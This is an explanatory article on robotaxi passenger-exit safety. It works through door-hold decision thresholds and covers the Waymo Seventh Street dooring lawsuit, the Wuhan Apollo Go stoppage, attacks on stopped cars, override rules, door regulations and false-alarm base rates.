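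A threshold this low is hard for a detector to meet, because *p* stays above zero even when the car detects no cyclist. In the invented example with 1,000 door openings in traffic, the strict detector detected no cyclist on 945 occasions, but a cyclist was approaching on five of them, or 0.5%. If one in ten of those cyclists would be hit, *p* is about 0.05% and the car should release the door. If one in three would be hit, *p* is nearly 0.2% and the car should keep the door shut, although it has detected nobody. With the lenient detector, which missed only one cyclist, *p* would be about 0.04% even at that rate.

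So far, *D* includes only the nuisance of waiting, but sometimes a passenger must get out, for instance because of smoke in the cabin. Let *q* be the probability of this, and let the harm of being trapped be 10,000. Then *D* = 1 + 10,000*q*, and the car should hold the door shut only if *p* is above (1 + 10,000*q*)/1,000.

| Probability that the passenger must escape (*q*) | Cost of holding (*D*) | Hold the door if *p* is above |
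|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 101 | 10.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,001 | Never |

In the last row, *p* would have to exceed 100.1%, which is impossible. Even a certain collision would then be the lesser expected cost.

If *p* is 5%, the car should hold the door when *q* is 0.0001 and open it when *q* is 0.01. The cyclist, the distance and the reading from every outward-facing sensor could be identical in both cases, because the difference is inside the cabin or in the passenger's reason for leaving. Waymo lists help in an emergency among the uses of its cars' interior cameras, but its description of the door alert does not mention the cameras.

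A second pull on the handle makes it more likely that the passenger has to escape. Suppose *q* starts at 0.0001, everyone who has to escape pulls again after the car holds the door shut, and only one in 100 of the others does. After the second pull, *q* is about 0.01, and the threshold rises from 0.2% to about 10%. This partly supports using a two-stage handle rather than a lock that ignores repeated attempts. However, a second pull may also mean that the passenger thinks the door is stuck, and with the cyclist three seconds away, *p* may well be above 10%.

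The length of the hold also matters. The harm of 10,000 is for a hold that prevents escape altogether. If the car holds the door for three seconds and then lets go, most passengers in an emergency would still get out in time. If the delay does them an average harm of 100, *D* is 1 + 100*q*, and even with *q* at 0.1 the car should hold whenever *p* is above 1.1%. A hold that ends by itself is therefore much easier to justify than a lock, unless the car keeps renewing it for one cyclist after another.

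The calculation can also include a warning. If a share *w* of passengers heed it, and *c* is the loss from annoyance and reduced credibility, the expected loss is (1 − *w*)*pH* + *c*. With *w* at 0.8, *c* at 0.1 and *q* still at 0.0001, a warning is the best choice when *p* is between about 0.01% and 0.95%. Below that range it is better to do nothing, and above it, to hold the door shut. The formula for a warning doesn't include *q* because anyone who needs to get out still can.

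On these numbers, a warning alone is not enough when a cyclist is clearly about to pass. If *p* is 50%, the warning has an expected loss of about 100, against 2 for the hold, and the warning becomes the better choice only if at least one passenger in 100 has to escape. Waymo might reasonably object that more riders heed its alerts than the four in five assumed here, or that locks sometimes jam, which the calculation ignores. Testing the first objection would require rider data from the company. Adding the losses together also hides that they fall on different people, since the cyclist suffers the collision while the passenger waits or cannot get out.

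### The crash on Seventh Street

The best-documented dooring by a robotaxi passenger happened in San Francisco on 16 February 2025, shortly after noon. Jenifer Hanki was cycling in a marked bike lane on Seventh Street. A driverless Waymo with four passengers had stopped at the kerb to let them out, and the passenger in the left rear seat opened the door into the lane. Hanki hit the door and then the side of another Waymo, which was on the far side of the bike lane. An ambulance took her to hospital.

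Hanki's lawyers and Waymo disagree about what that outer car was doing. Stephenson and Noosha (2025), in *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages*, allege that it was merging towards the kerb for its own drop-off and had crossed into the bike lane, leaving Hanki no room to steer around the door. Waymo filed a crash report with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which published it as *Report 30270-9987* (2025). In it, Waymo says that both cars were parked, with the bike lane between them, and that Hanki was passing through the gap when the door opened.

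Secondary accounts differ from the complaint. Bay Area Bicycle Law, Stephenson's firm, writes on its website that the outer car struck Hanki, but according to the complaint she collided with it. road.cc reports that the kerbside car was in the bike lane, rather than at the kerb beside it as described in the complaint.

If the outer car was moving, its automated driving system may have failed to give way to a cyclist, which is a separate problem from door safety. If it was parked, Waymo has to explain why two of its cars were letting passengers out on either side of a bike lane. A passenger leaving the outer car by its kerbside door could also have stepped into a cyclist's path.

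Hanki says the passengers told her that no alert sounded. Her lawyers allege that Safe Exit malfunctioned, failed to engage or had a flawed design. Waymo's crash report does not mention an alert. The Waymo may have failed to detect Hanki, or detected her but predicted that she would stop behind the cars. The alert may also have come too late, or gone unnoticed by the four passengers, who Hanki says were on their first Waymo ride. It is unclear from the public accounts which of these happened, but the car's logs could probably show it.

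*San Francisco bicyclist sues over crash involving 2 Waymo cars* (Mace, 2025) is a cycling forum repost of a *San Francisco Chronicle* report. Hanki told the newspaper that she had injuries to her brain, spine and soft tissue and had been unable to return to work. Waymo initially reported the alleged injury as minor and later raised it to moderate. Hanki also argued that taxi drivers prevent such crashes by watching the traffic and telling passengers when to get out. Some do, but in 2011, when all the cars had human drivers, nearly a fifth of Chicago's injured cyclists were victims of dooring.

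Waymo declined to comment on the lawsuit but told the *Chronicle* that it gives riders and nearby road users "supplementary alerts". It also cited its own finding of 78% fewer injuries from collisions than human drivers would cause over the same distance. That figure covers all kinds of crashes, so it does not measure how often Waymo's passengers open doors into cyclists or show whether the alert worked on Seventh Street.

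Hanki sued Waymo and Alphabet on 6 June 2025 for battery, intentional infliction of emotional distress, negligence and strict product liability. She is asking for a jury trial and punitive damages. Battery normally means deliberate contact, so her lawyers argue that Waymo was "substantially certain" its drop-off method would lead to doorings. The product liability claim doesn't require such knowledge and alleges that the drop-off software and the door warning are defective parts of a product.

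The lawyers also accuse Waymo of misleading California's regulators about how safely its cars choose stopping places. Their main quotations come from a safety plan dated March 2025, the month after the crash, so they do not by themselves show what Waymo told the regulators before the crash.

The allegations remain unproven. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1537* (2026) lists no ruling or settlement, but the entry, created in June 2026, relies on a single newspaper report from June 2025 and could easily omit a later development.

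### Where the car stops

Much of the dispute is about where the car stopped. According to the complaint, the kerbside car had stopped beside a sign that forbids stopping at any time, except by six-wheel commercial vehicles, which may stop for up to 30 minutes. If that is right, the stop was a mistake even if Safe Exit worked perfectly. A missing alert would be a separate fault, whether or not the stop was legal.

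The car may have been very close to a better place to stop. In the thread that Mace started, another forum member looked up the block on Google Street View and found two kerb rules. Stopping is banned for roughly the first 50 feet (15 metres), next to the end of the bike lane. After that, the bike lane ends and the kerb is reserved for passenger loading. The member was not sure which stretch the car had stopped in. If it was the stretch described in the complaint, the car could have driven a few car lengths further to a legal loading zone with no bike lane beside its left-hand doors.

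In the 2026 safety plan, Waymo describes stopping and parking laws as one of several considerations in choosing where to stop, along with safety, the rider's experience and congestion. The car weighs these using its maps and current sensor data, such as whether the kerb is free. Riders who dislike where it has stopped can press a "Pull ahead" button to send it to the next suitable place. The button helps only if they notice the problem, and first-time riders may assume that the car has stopped in a good place.

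Choosing a safer place to stop reduces the danger without requiring the car to detect any particular cyclist. Suppose a cyclist is about to pass during 5% of door openings at one kerb and 0.5% at another, and the car misses one cyclist in 50. Over 100,000 openings at each kerb, it would miss 100 cyclists at the busy one and ten at the quiet one. To miss only ten at the busy kerb, it would have to miss just one cyclist in 500. Signs and bike lanes also stay in place, so Waymo can check them on a map long before a passenger gets in.

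Passengers sometimes open the door before the drop-off. In a crash that Waymo reported to NHTSA (2025), the car was queuing at a red light when its passenger opened the right rear door as a person on a scooter came past. The same thing happened with a cyclist in a bike lane in NHTSA's *Report 30270-14232* (2026), after the passengers had taken off their seat belts to get out. The cyclist reported minor injuries, and Waymo's account does not mention whether an alert sounded. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-11205* (2025), a rider chose to end the trip while the car was stopped at a red light. The car parked in its lane, and the report records a collision with a cyclist.

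A check that begins only as the car nears its destination would miss the two door openings in the queues. ElShenawy and Mandi's alternative could catch them because it starts the check when a passenger moves towards a door. Holding the door shut also burdens the passenger less at a red light than at the end of a trip, because the car can offer to pull over somewhere safer, though this wouldn't help a passenger who has to escape at once.

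In both queue crashes the door was on the right, which is normally the kerb side in the United States. The door was also on the right in two crashes at ordinary drop-offs, one with a cyclist (NHTSA's *Report 30270-8685*, 2024) and one with a scooter rider (NHTSA's *Report 30270-11452*, 2025). So telling passengers to use the other door is safe only if the car has checked that side too.

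## Passengers who cannot safely leave the car

News reports often call a robotaxi passenger "trapped" without making clear what kept the passenger inside. The door may not open, or it may be unsafe to get out because of moving traffic or an attacker outside. An emergency release helps only when the door will not open. A passenger surrounded by traffic needs the other vehicles to stop or the robotaxi to move somewhere safer, and a passenger under attack usually wants the doors locked and the car to drive away.

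In the best-known cases, a stuck door was rarely the problem.

| Incident | Could the passengers open the door? | What was outside |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Go cars in Wuhan, March 2026 | Yes, according to the police | Fast traffic on both sides of some cars |
| Doug Fulop's Waymo, San Francisco, January 2026 | No report of a fault | A man threatening to kill the passengers |
| Sherman Watson's Waymo, San Francisco, May 2026 | No report of a fault | Two men smashing the windows |
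| Becky Navarro's Waymo, Austin, 2025 | Disputed | Disputed: an expressway, or a 30 mph road with a pavement |

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer cited by GDN Online put the number of cars at 100 or more. The officer said passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out in heavy traffic and called the police instead. The police reported no injuries.

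Courthouse News' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* reports that passengers hesitated to get out because some cars had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, an elevated road without traffic lights, and other vehicles were passing on both sides.

How passengers fared that evening depended on where the car had stopped and whether anyone answered the phone. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one rider whose car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen displayed a message to stay inside and wait about five minutes for staff. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the rider pressed the SOS button. Customer service answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and let the rider get out. The button that opens the door worked normally.

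Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* describes Luka, a 26-year-old livestreamer whose robotaxi stopped on an expressway. He made more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes before he reached customer service, which asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a place where he could get out safely. He was inside for nearly two hours. A passenger in 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) says that the system hung up each time they pressed the emergency button, and that they called the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered.

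*Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some people could not open the doors at all. The police officer's statement contradicts this, and none of the passengers above describes a stuck door. Among 100 cars, one or two may have had stuck doors, but the documented problem was traffic, and an overwhelmed support line made it worse.

Neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not. The most likely explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and each carried out its programmed stop. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the hundred days after the stoppage, presents this as fact but names no source. This explanation fits the "network fault"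 that customer service mentioned. Analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) also suspect either the cloud connection or a flaw in the algorithms.

Whatever the cause, it stopped the cars and overloaded their support staff at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure. As an invented example, suppose ten support staff each need six minutes per call. They can easily handle a few breakdowns in an evening, but if 100 passengers call at once, the last ten wait 54 minutes for an answer.

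Chinese authorities reacted by halting the industry's growth. In April, three agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis, and the industry ministry told local governments to find and fix problems (Wang and Woo, 2026, *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests*). The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had also stopped issuing new permits. The pause kept companies from expanding their fleets, starting new tests or entering more cities (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Regulators finished a review of the whole industry in late June, and some cities then gradually began issuing permits again. Apollo Go had suspended its entire Wuhan service on 1 April. By August, riders could hail its cars again in some outer districts, away from the busiest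 roads.

### When stopping is the hazard

Stopping is the usual fallback after a fault. It works well at the kerb of a quiet street, but a car that stops in the middle lane of an expressway becomes an obstacle.

Suppose a driver is following a van at 22 metres a second (about 80 km/h). The van changes lanes and reveals a stopped robotaxi 50 metres ahead. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 73 metres to stop, so it hits the robotaxi at almost 17 metres a second (60 km/h). The 凤凰网 commentary reports that several drivers in Wuhan could not avoid the stopped cars in time and rear-ended them.

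If a passenger stays in the stopped car, another vehicle may hit it, but her seat belt and the body of the car give her some protection. If she gets out, she has neither. Crossing a 3.5-metre lane at a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second takes 2.5 seconds, and a vehicle travelling at 22 metres a second covers 55 metres in that time. On an elevated road, there may be no pavement on the other side. Most passengers are probably safer inside, so customer service gave Luka reasonable advice, though it left him without help for far too long. The reasoning behind the door-hold threshold could even justify keeping the door shut, but a hold that waits for a gap in expressway traffic might never end.

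If the car caught fire in a middle lane, the passenger would have to get out regardless of the traffic. GDN Online reports that a robotaxi of the Chinese company Pony.ai caught fire on a Beijing road in May 2025, without injuring anyone.

A better fallback would reduce the number of passengers who face this choice. A car that loses its cloud connection can still use its cameras and lidar, so if that was the fault in Wuhan, the cars might have been able to drive on to a hard shoulder or a side street. A car whose sensors have failed may have to stop where it is. Where a car should stop therefore depends on what has gone wrong, so it should not always stop immediately.

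FintecDaily quotes an industry insider who defends the Wuhan stops as a deliberate safety strategy. That is a fair defence of one car stopping, but TechNode's analysts point out that the designers may not have considered the effect on traffic when many cars stop together. Gioino reports that Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars likewise blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles during the San Francisco power outage in December 2025. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, complained that police and other responders had to move the cars themselves. Waymo has since updated its software, but the city's mayor wrote in July 2026 that its cars had again become stuck in traffic lanes during the Independence Day fireworks (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

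### Attackers who stop the car

In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding across San Francisco in a Waymo when a man walked in front of the car, turned back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and open its locked doors, and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The fullest account is a New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). The Times reviewed a police report that supported Fulop's account.

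The passengers called the emergency number and Waymo's support line. Waymo's staff replied that they would not direct the car to drive away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on. This distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

In *Locked Inside a Robotaxi*, Landes wrongly calls the car a Tesla and wrongly blames the locked doors for trapping Fulop. Fulop thought it was unsafe to get out and run because the man was trying to get in. The locks protected the passengers, but the passengers had no way to make the car drive away.

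Sherman Watson describes a longer attack. On 9 May 2026, two men stopped his Waymo at Pierce and Lombard streets in San Francisco, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). One of them grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed where it was. The men climbed on it and smashed its windows, and the windscreen shattered in front of Watson, who was in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes he could not sound the horn or persuade customer service to move the car, according to Barmann's summary of Watson's interview with the San Francisco Chronicle. He reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. Waymo refused to give him its video of the attack, so the details rest largely on his account, although the police recorded the incident as "malicious mischief".

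Other passengers have drawn different conclusions from similar experiences. In 2024, two men stood in front of Amina Green's Waymo in San Francisco and harassed her. She felt like "a sitting duck", but still considered Waymo safer than riding with some of the human drivers she had met. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's car. He felt safe inside, and thought a driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

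Leaving the car can put passengers in more danger. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes women who left their Waymo while men were jumping on it, and who were then locked out. Staying inside is not completely safe either, because car windows can break. The SF District Attorney alleges that in August 2025 a man stamped on the windscreen of an occupied Waymo about five times, then jumped on it with both feet and caved it in.

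These attacks work even when the car's perception is correct. The car detects a person next to its bumper, predicts that it would hit them if it moved, and stays still, as it would for a child chasing a ball. An attacker who knows this only has to stay close. A human driver is less predictable and might risk injuring the attacker.

### What an escape rule would risk

Suppose a fleet's cars may push past anyone they identify as an attacker. Somebody stands close in front of one of the cars on a million occasions, and on 100 of these the person is attacking it. (These numbers are invented.) A very good detector flags 95 of the attackers and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the other people. It would still raise about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten escapes would endanger somebody harmless, such as a drunk leaning on the bonnet, a police officer with a raised hand, or a parent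 hammering on the window because a child has crawled under the car.

The car could also require the passenger to ask for the escape. If only one passenger in 100 asked when there was no attack, the number of harmless people at risk would fall from about 1,000 to ten. But the parent hammering on the window could easily both frighten the passenger and fool the detector, so the real number would probably be higher. Some passengers would also ask because a protester or a slow pedestrian was in the way.

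The possible harms also differ in severity. Gazetteer SF searched for reports of robotaxi passengers being violently assaulted or robbed and found none. The only physical injury in the two 2026 accounts is Watson's possible cut, whereas a car that drives into a bystander can kill them. But Watson's attackers had broken the glass and could perhaps have reached him, so the absence of serious injuries may be partly luck.

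This supports starting with responses that do little harm if the car is mistaken. The car could sound the horn, announce that its cameras are recording, or reverse slowly if nobody is behind it. Giving Watson control of the horn would not have required the car to judge who was an attacker.

### Who may overrule the car

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, told Gazetteer SF that human drivers are "captain of the ship" and deal with anything that happens to the vehicle. A computer that can only navigate traffic does not do the rest of that job. He examined the problem earlier in *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022), an excerpt from one of his books.

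Passengers may need to get out urgently because of a cabin fire, an attack of claustrophobia or a threatening fellow passenger. Koopman doubts that anyone can list all the reasons, let alone weigh each in advance. Designers therefore cannot rely on a fixed list of emergencies in which the car opens its doors. Koopman thinks a moving car should sometimes let a passenger out on request, though it should probably stop first.

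Passengers may also need a stopped car to move. Koopman's examples include a threat at a traffic light and someone posing as a police officer who has pulled the car over. Someone fleeing a wildfire might want the car to drive through smoke that its designers programmed it to avoid. A human driver can take these risks and accept responsibility for the result, but a robotaxi may have nobody on board who can do so.

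Passengers could also misuse an override, for example by stopping the car to block traffic or getting out on a bridge that has no footway. Koopman would probably not let an eight-year-old leave a school vehicle in the middle of a highway to avoid going to school, but a 14-year-old might be mature enough to lead a younger sibling out of a cabin filling with smoke. He also asks whether a drunk adult should be able to overrule the car. Requiring a sober, licensed driver would remove much of the benefit of a robotaxi, since people who can't or shouldn't drive are among those it could help most.

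The rules need not be the same for every override. Opening the door of a stationary car mainly endangers the passenger and anyone about to pass, and the passenger may have only seconds to escape a fire. These are good reasons to let almost anyone open the door. Ordering the car to drive towards a person puts almost all the danger on somebody else, so that override should have much stricter conditions.

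Remote staff could judge individual requests, but Koopman warns that they are expensive and that passengers may wait too long in an emergency. He expected remote help to work worst in a disaster, when many passengers need it at once, and events in Wuhan supported his prediction. In San Francisco, Waymo's staff stayed on the phone with Fulop throughout the attack, but company policy prevented them from doing what he wanted.

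Gazetteer SF raises the possibility of a small team of crisis specialists who could take full control of a car. Such a team might have helped Fulop or Watson, because both attacks lasted several minutes. Someone would still have to decide who is responsible if a specialist, watching through the car's cameras, runs over a bystander.

### Four ways to release a door

Designers can give the passenger a mechanical release, make the door open on a second pull of the handle or after a fixed delay, or let remote staff decide whether to open it. The table compares these designs in three situations, assuming that the second-pull and delay designs open the door electrically.

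| Design | Fire in the cabin, power lost | Cyclist three seconds away | Child who wants to get out in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical release | Opens at once if the passenger can find it | No protection | No protection |
| Second pull | May not work | Protection until the second pull | Little protection |
| Five-second delay | May not work | The cyclist passes first | Little protection |
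| Remote staff | Useless if the connection is lost too | The cyclist passes while the passenger waits | Staff can refuse |

A mechanical release is the most dependable way out because it needs no power, software or permission. For the same reason, the car cannot stop a passenger from using it when leaving is a mistake. Designers could hide or cover it to discourage casual use, but a passenger in a smoke-filled cabin would then take longer to find it.

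The first pull of a Waymo's door handle unlocks the door, and the second opens it. But in a disputed incident in Austin, Becky Navarro and her companions said that their Waymo stopped on the MoPac Expressway and would not let them out (IBTimes UK, *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street*). In Navarro's video, the screen displays a request for the passengers to leave while a voice warns them of approaching vehicles. She said the doors unlocked only after she threatened to broadcast live on TikTok.

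Waymo disputed almost all of this. It said that the passengers had pressed the "pull over" button, that the car had stopped at the side of a 30 mph road with a pavement, and that its staff never unlocked the doors remotely. It also said the passengers could have left at any time by pulling the handle twice. If so, the door worked, but this would not have been obvious to someone who pulled once, felt nothing move and heard a warning about traffic. The car's records could show how often the passengers pulled the handle and when. Even if the records confirm Waymo's account, a passenger who has not been told about the second pull may not work it out during a fire.

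A timed release avoids this confusion if the car counts down aloud. A five-second delay is long enough for the cyclist in the running example to pass, and usually short enough for a passenger to escape a fire. Another cyclist may be right behind the first, so the passenger would still need to look. The delay must run from the first pull and not restart for each new cyclist.

A car could combine these designs by delaying the ordinary handle for a few seconds, providing a separate mechanical release that always works, and having remote staff help passengers who are unsure what to do. This would solve most cases of doors that will not open. It would have done little to help Luka in the middle lane, and it would not have helped Fulop, who wanted his doors to stay shut.

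### What the law requires

US law on car doors is mainly about keeping them closed. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 206 is meant to reduce the chance that a crash throws people out. NHTSA's *Standard No. 206; Door locks and door retention components* (2010) requires each rear side door to have at least one lock that disables the inside handle when engaged. Unlocking and opening the door must be separate actions, and Waymo's two pulls appear to satisfy this requirement.

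The release for this lock must be inside the car, within easy reach of the driver "or an occupant seated adjacent to the door". In a robotaxi, a release beside the empty driver's seat seems to meet this wording, but it is no use to someone in the back. The standard also does not forbid an additional lock that the passenger cannot release, limit how long a door may stay locked, or require a release that works without power.

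The standard requires a door hold in one case. If a side door is hinged at the rear and can open independently of the other doors, its inside handle must not work at 4 km/h or more. This requirement no longer applies once the car has stopped, which is when the car must decide whether to hold a door shut because a cyclist is passing.

The standard may not even require a handle. Jones (1988), then NHTSA's chief counsel, told Nevada's taxi regulator that it did not require handles on rear doors. She was interpreting older wording, but the later text, which refers to an "interior door handle or other interior latch release control", does not clearly require manufacturers to fit one either.

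The current rule for rear doors dates from NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Door Locks and Door Retention Components* (2007), which aligned the standard with the first global technical regulation for vehicles. NHTSA later found that it had left in an older paragraph about rear locks that the 2007 rule made redundant. TÜV Rheinland's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 206* reports that NHTSA has deleted that paragraph, effective 6 July 2026. The deletion makes no practical difference to passengers.

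UN Regulation 11, which European and many other countries apply, also covers latches, hinges and locks, mainly to keep doors shut in a crash. The European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles go further and require a way out of a stationary vehicle in an emergency.

In February 2026, China's industry ministry published a mandatory standard that requires car doors to have mechanical releases on the inside and outside. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and models that already have approval get two more years to comply. The standard should help passengers get out of a car that has lost power, but most of the stranded riders in Wuhan had doors that worked.

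A separate Chinese standard is more relevant to these passengers. It covers automated driving systems and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers will have to run simulations, closed-course tests and road trials before deploying such a system (*China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The 凤凰网 commentary describes a near-final draft from June, which required a car to carry out a "reasonable" control strategy by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. That wording would prevent a manufacturer from relying on remote staff to rescue the car, but it would not clearly prohibit another stop in the middle lane.

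## From a small error rate to a number of failures

To estimate how many passengers will get stuck or open a door into a cyclist, engineers multiply the car's error rate by its exposure, which is the number of chances it has to make a mistake. They count exposure in miles, rides or door openings.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Suppose the car decides once per ride whether to release a door, give a warning or hold the door shut. The table shows how many of these decisions would be wrong at different levels of accuracy.

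| Correct exit decisions | Wrong decisions a month | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15,288 | About 510 a day |
| 99.9% | 1,529 | About 51 a day |
| 99.99% | 153 | About 5 a day |
| 99.999% | 15 | One every two days |
| 99.9999% | 1.5 | One every three weeks |

One decision per ride is a low estimate. The Waymo on Seventh Street was letting out four people, and doors also open at pick-up. If the average ride had four door openings, the table's counts of wrong decisions would all be four times as high.

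Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per mile or per ride. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's California mileage rose 18% while its rides fell 3%, because the cars drove much further without passengers. By the third quarter, 47.9% of the miles had no rider aboard. If the door system had made the same number of errors per ride in both quarters, its errors per mile would have fallen by about 18% without any improvement. The cars needed remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, but Hubbard's figures imply that the rate per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to 4. Miles are a sensible unit for problems such as an empty car getting stuck behind a lorry, but door errors are better counted per ride, or ideally per door opening.

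### Why most wrong decisions hurt nobody

Most wrong decisions at the door are harmless because nobody is coming. Suppose that a cyclist is close at 1% of exits, the car misses 1 in 1,000 of these cyclists, and half of passengers don't look before opening the door. September's rides would include about 15,288 exits with a cyclist close by. The car would miss the cyclist at about 15 of these exits, and at about 7.6 of those the passenger would open the door without looking. At 99.9% accuracy, nearly all of the 1,529 wrong decisions would be needless warnings or holds.

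In this calculation, only the number of rides comes from records. The other three inputs are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to all of them. The next table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

| Assumption | Favourable value | Dangerous openings a month | Unfavourable value | Dangerous openings a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits with a cyclist close (1%) | 0.1% | 0.8 | 5% | 38 |
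| Cyclists missed (1 in 1,000) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 1 in 100 | 76 |
| Passengers who do not look (50%) | 10% | 1.5 | 90% | 14 |

The estimate ranges from one dangerous opening every five and a half years, if all three values are favourable, to 688 a month, if all three are unfavourable.

Waymo could probably measure the first input from its own recordings, since its cars track nearby cyclists. Interior cameras might show how many passengers turn their heads. The miss rate is harder to measure, because a cyclist the system missed isn't in its list of objects. To find these cases, people would have to review the raw recordings or compare them with a separate sensor. The inputs also affect one another. If the cyclists the car misses are mostly unlit, perhaps 80% of passengers, instead of half, would fail to notice them, and the number of openings would rise from 7.6 to 12.

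Those 7.6 openings all follow a missed detection. In a car that only warns, passengers can also ignore a correct alert and open the door. If one in five did, as in the earlier comparison of warnings and holds, this would add about 3,055 dangerous openings each month, 400 times as many as missed detections would cause.

The collision record suggests that the estimate of 3,055 dangerous openings is much too high. At that rate, if one in ten openings hit the cyclist, ignored alerts would have caused about 815 doorings during the third quarter's 4.08 million rides. Waymo reported 201 collisions of all kinds in California in that quarter, and Hubbard notes that the regulator counts any contact, however minor. So cyclists must be close less often than assumed, passengers must heed more of the alerts, or cyclists must avoid more of the doors. But even if ignored alerts caused only a tenth as many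 dangerous openings, they would still cause about 40 times as many as missed detections. So passengers' trust in the warnings could matter more than further improvement in detection.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a car detects 99.9% of close cyclists and gives a false alarm at 2% of the passenger exits where no cyclist is close. If a cyclist is close at 1% of exits, 100,000 exits include 1,000 with a cyclist and 99,000 without. The car gives 999 true alarms and 1,980 false ones, so about one alarm in three is true.

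In general, if *h* is the share of exits with a hazard, *d* the share of hazards detected and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*). Statisticians call this a base-rate problem because the result depends heavily on how common the hazard is. Perfect detection would barely help here, raising the share of true alarms from 33.5% to 33.6%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 83%.

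The same detector's alarms are more likely to be true where cyclists are more common. Beside a busy bike lane where a cyclist is close at 10% of exits, 85% of its alarms are true, compared with about 5% on a quiet street where a cyclist is close at 0.1% of exits.

A passenger who takes two rides a week would get about three alarms a year from this car, and one of them would be true. She may not be able to tell which one, because if the cyclist passes while she is looking at the screen, the true alarm will seem false to her.

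Psychologists call the loss of trust that follows repeated false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, so if they expected half the alarms to be true, they responded to about half. The rest responded to all of them or none.

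If passengers did the same, a detector that misses more cyclists could be safer. The first detector gives 999 true alarms in 100,000 exits, and passengers would ignore about 664 of them. Now suppose that engineers raise the threshold, so that false alarms fall to 0.2% but the car detects only 98% of cyclists. It misses 20 cyclists instead of one, but 83% of its alarms are now true, so passengers would ignore only about 165 of the 980 true ones. If half of passengers look when there is no alarm, the total number of dangerous openings would fall from about 665 to 175. (These detection rates are invented.)

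Real passengers may behave better than this. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts warning air traffic controllers that two aircraft were on course to come too close. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the alert.

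Controllers are trained and have their own view of the traffic, whereas a robotaxi passenger may be tired, drunk or on their first ride. But a passenger can check with just a glance. Passengers may behave more like the controllers when they can see the lane clearly, and more like the participants in the 1995 experiment when it is dark.

A door hold works whether or not the passenger believes the warning, but false alarms can weaken it too. If most holds are unnecessary, regular riders may learn to pull the handle twice every time. The second pull would then no longer be good evidence of an emergency, and the hold would protect fewer cyclists.

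### Emergency calls about sleeping riders

Robotaxi companies already have a base-rate problem with passengers who don't get out. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride in Los Angeles. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called emergency services. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended.

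When Cruise was still operating in San Francisco, its staff made three such calls in about two months, according to Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of*. The responders found sleeping passengers.

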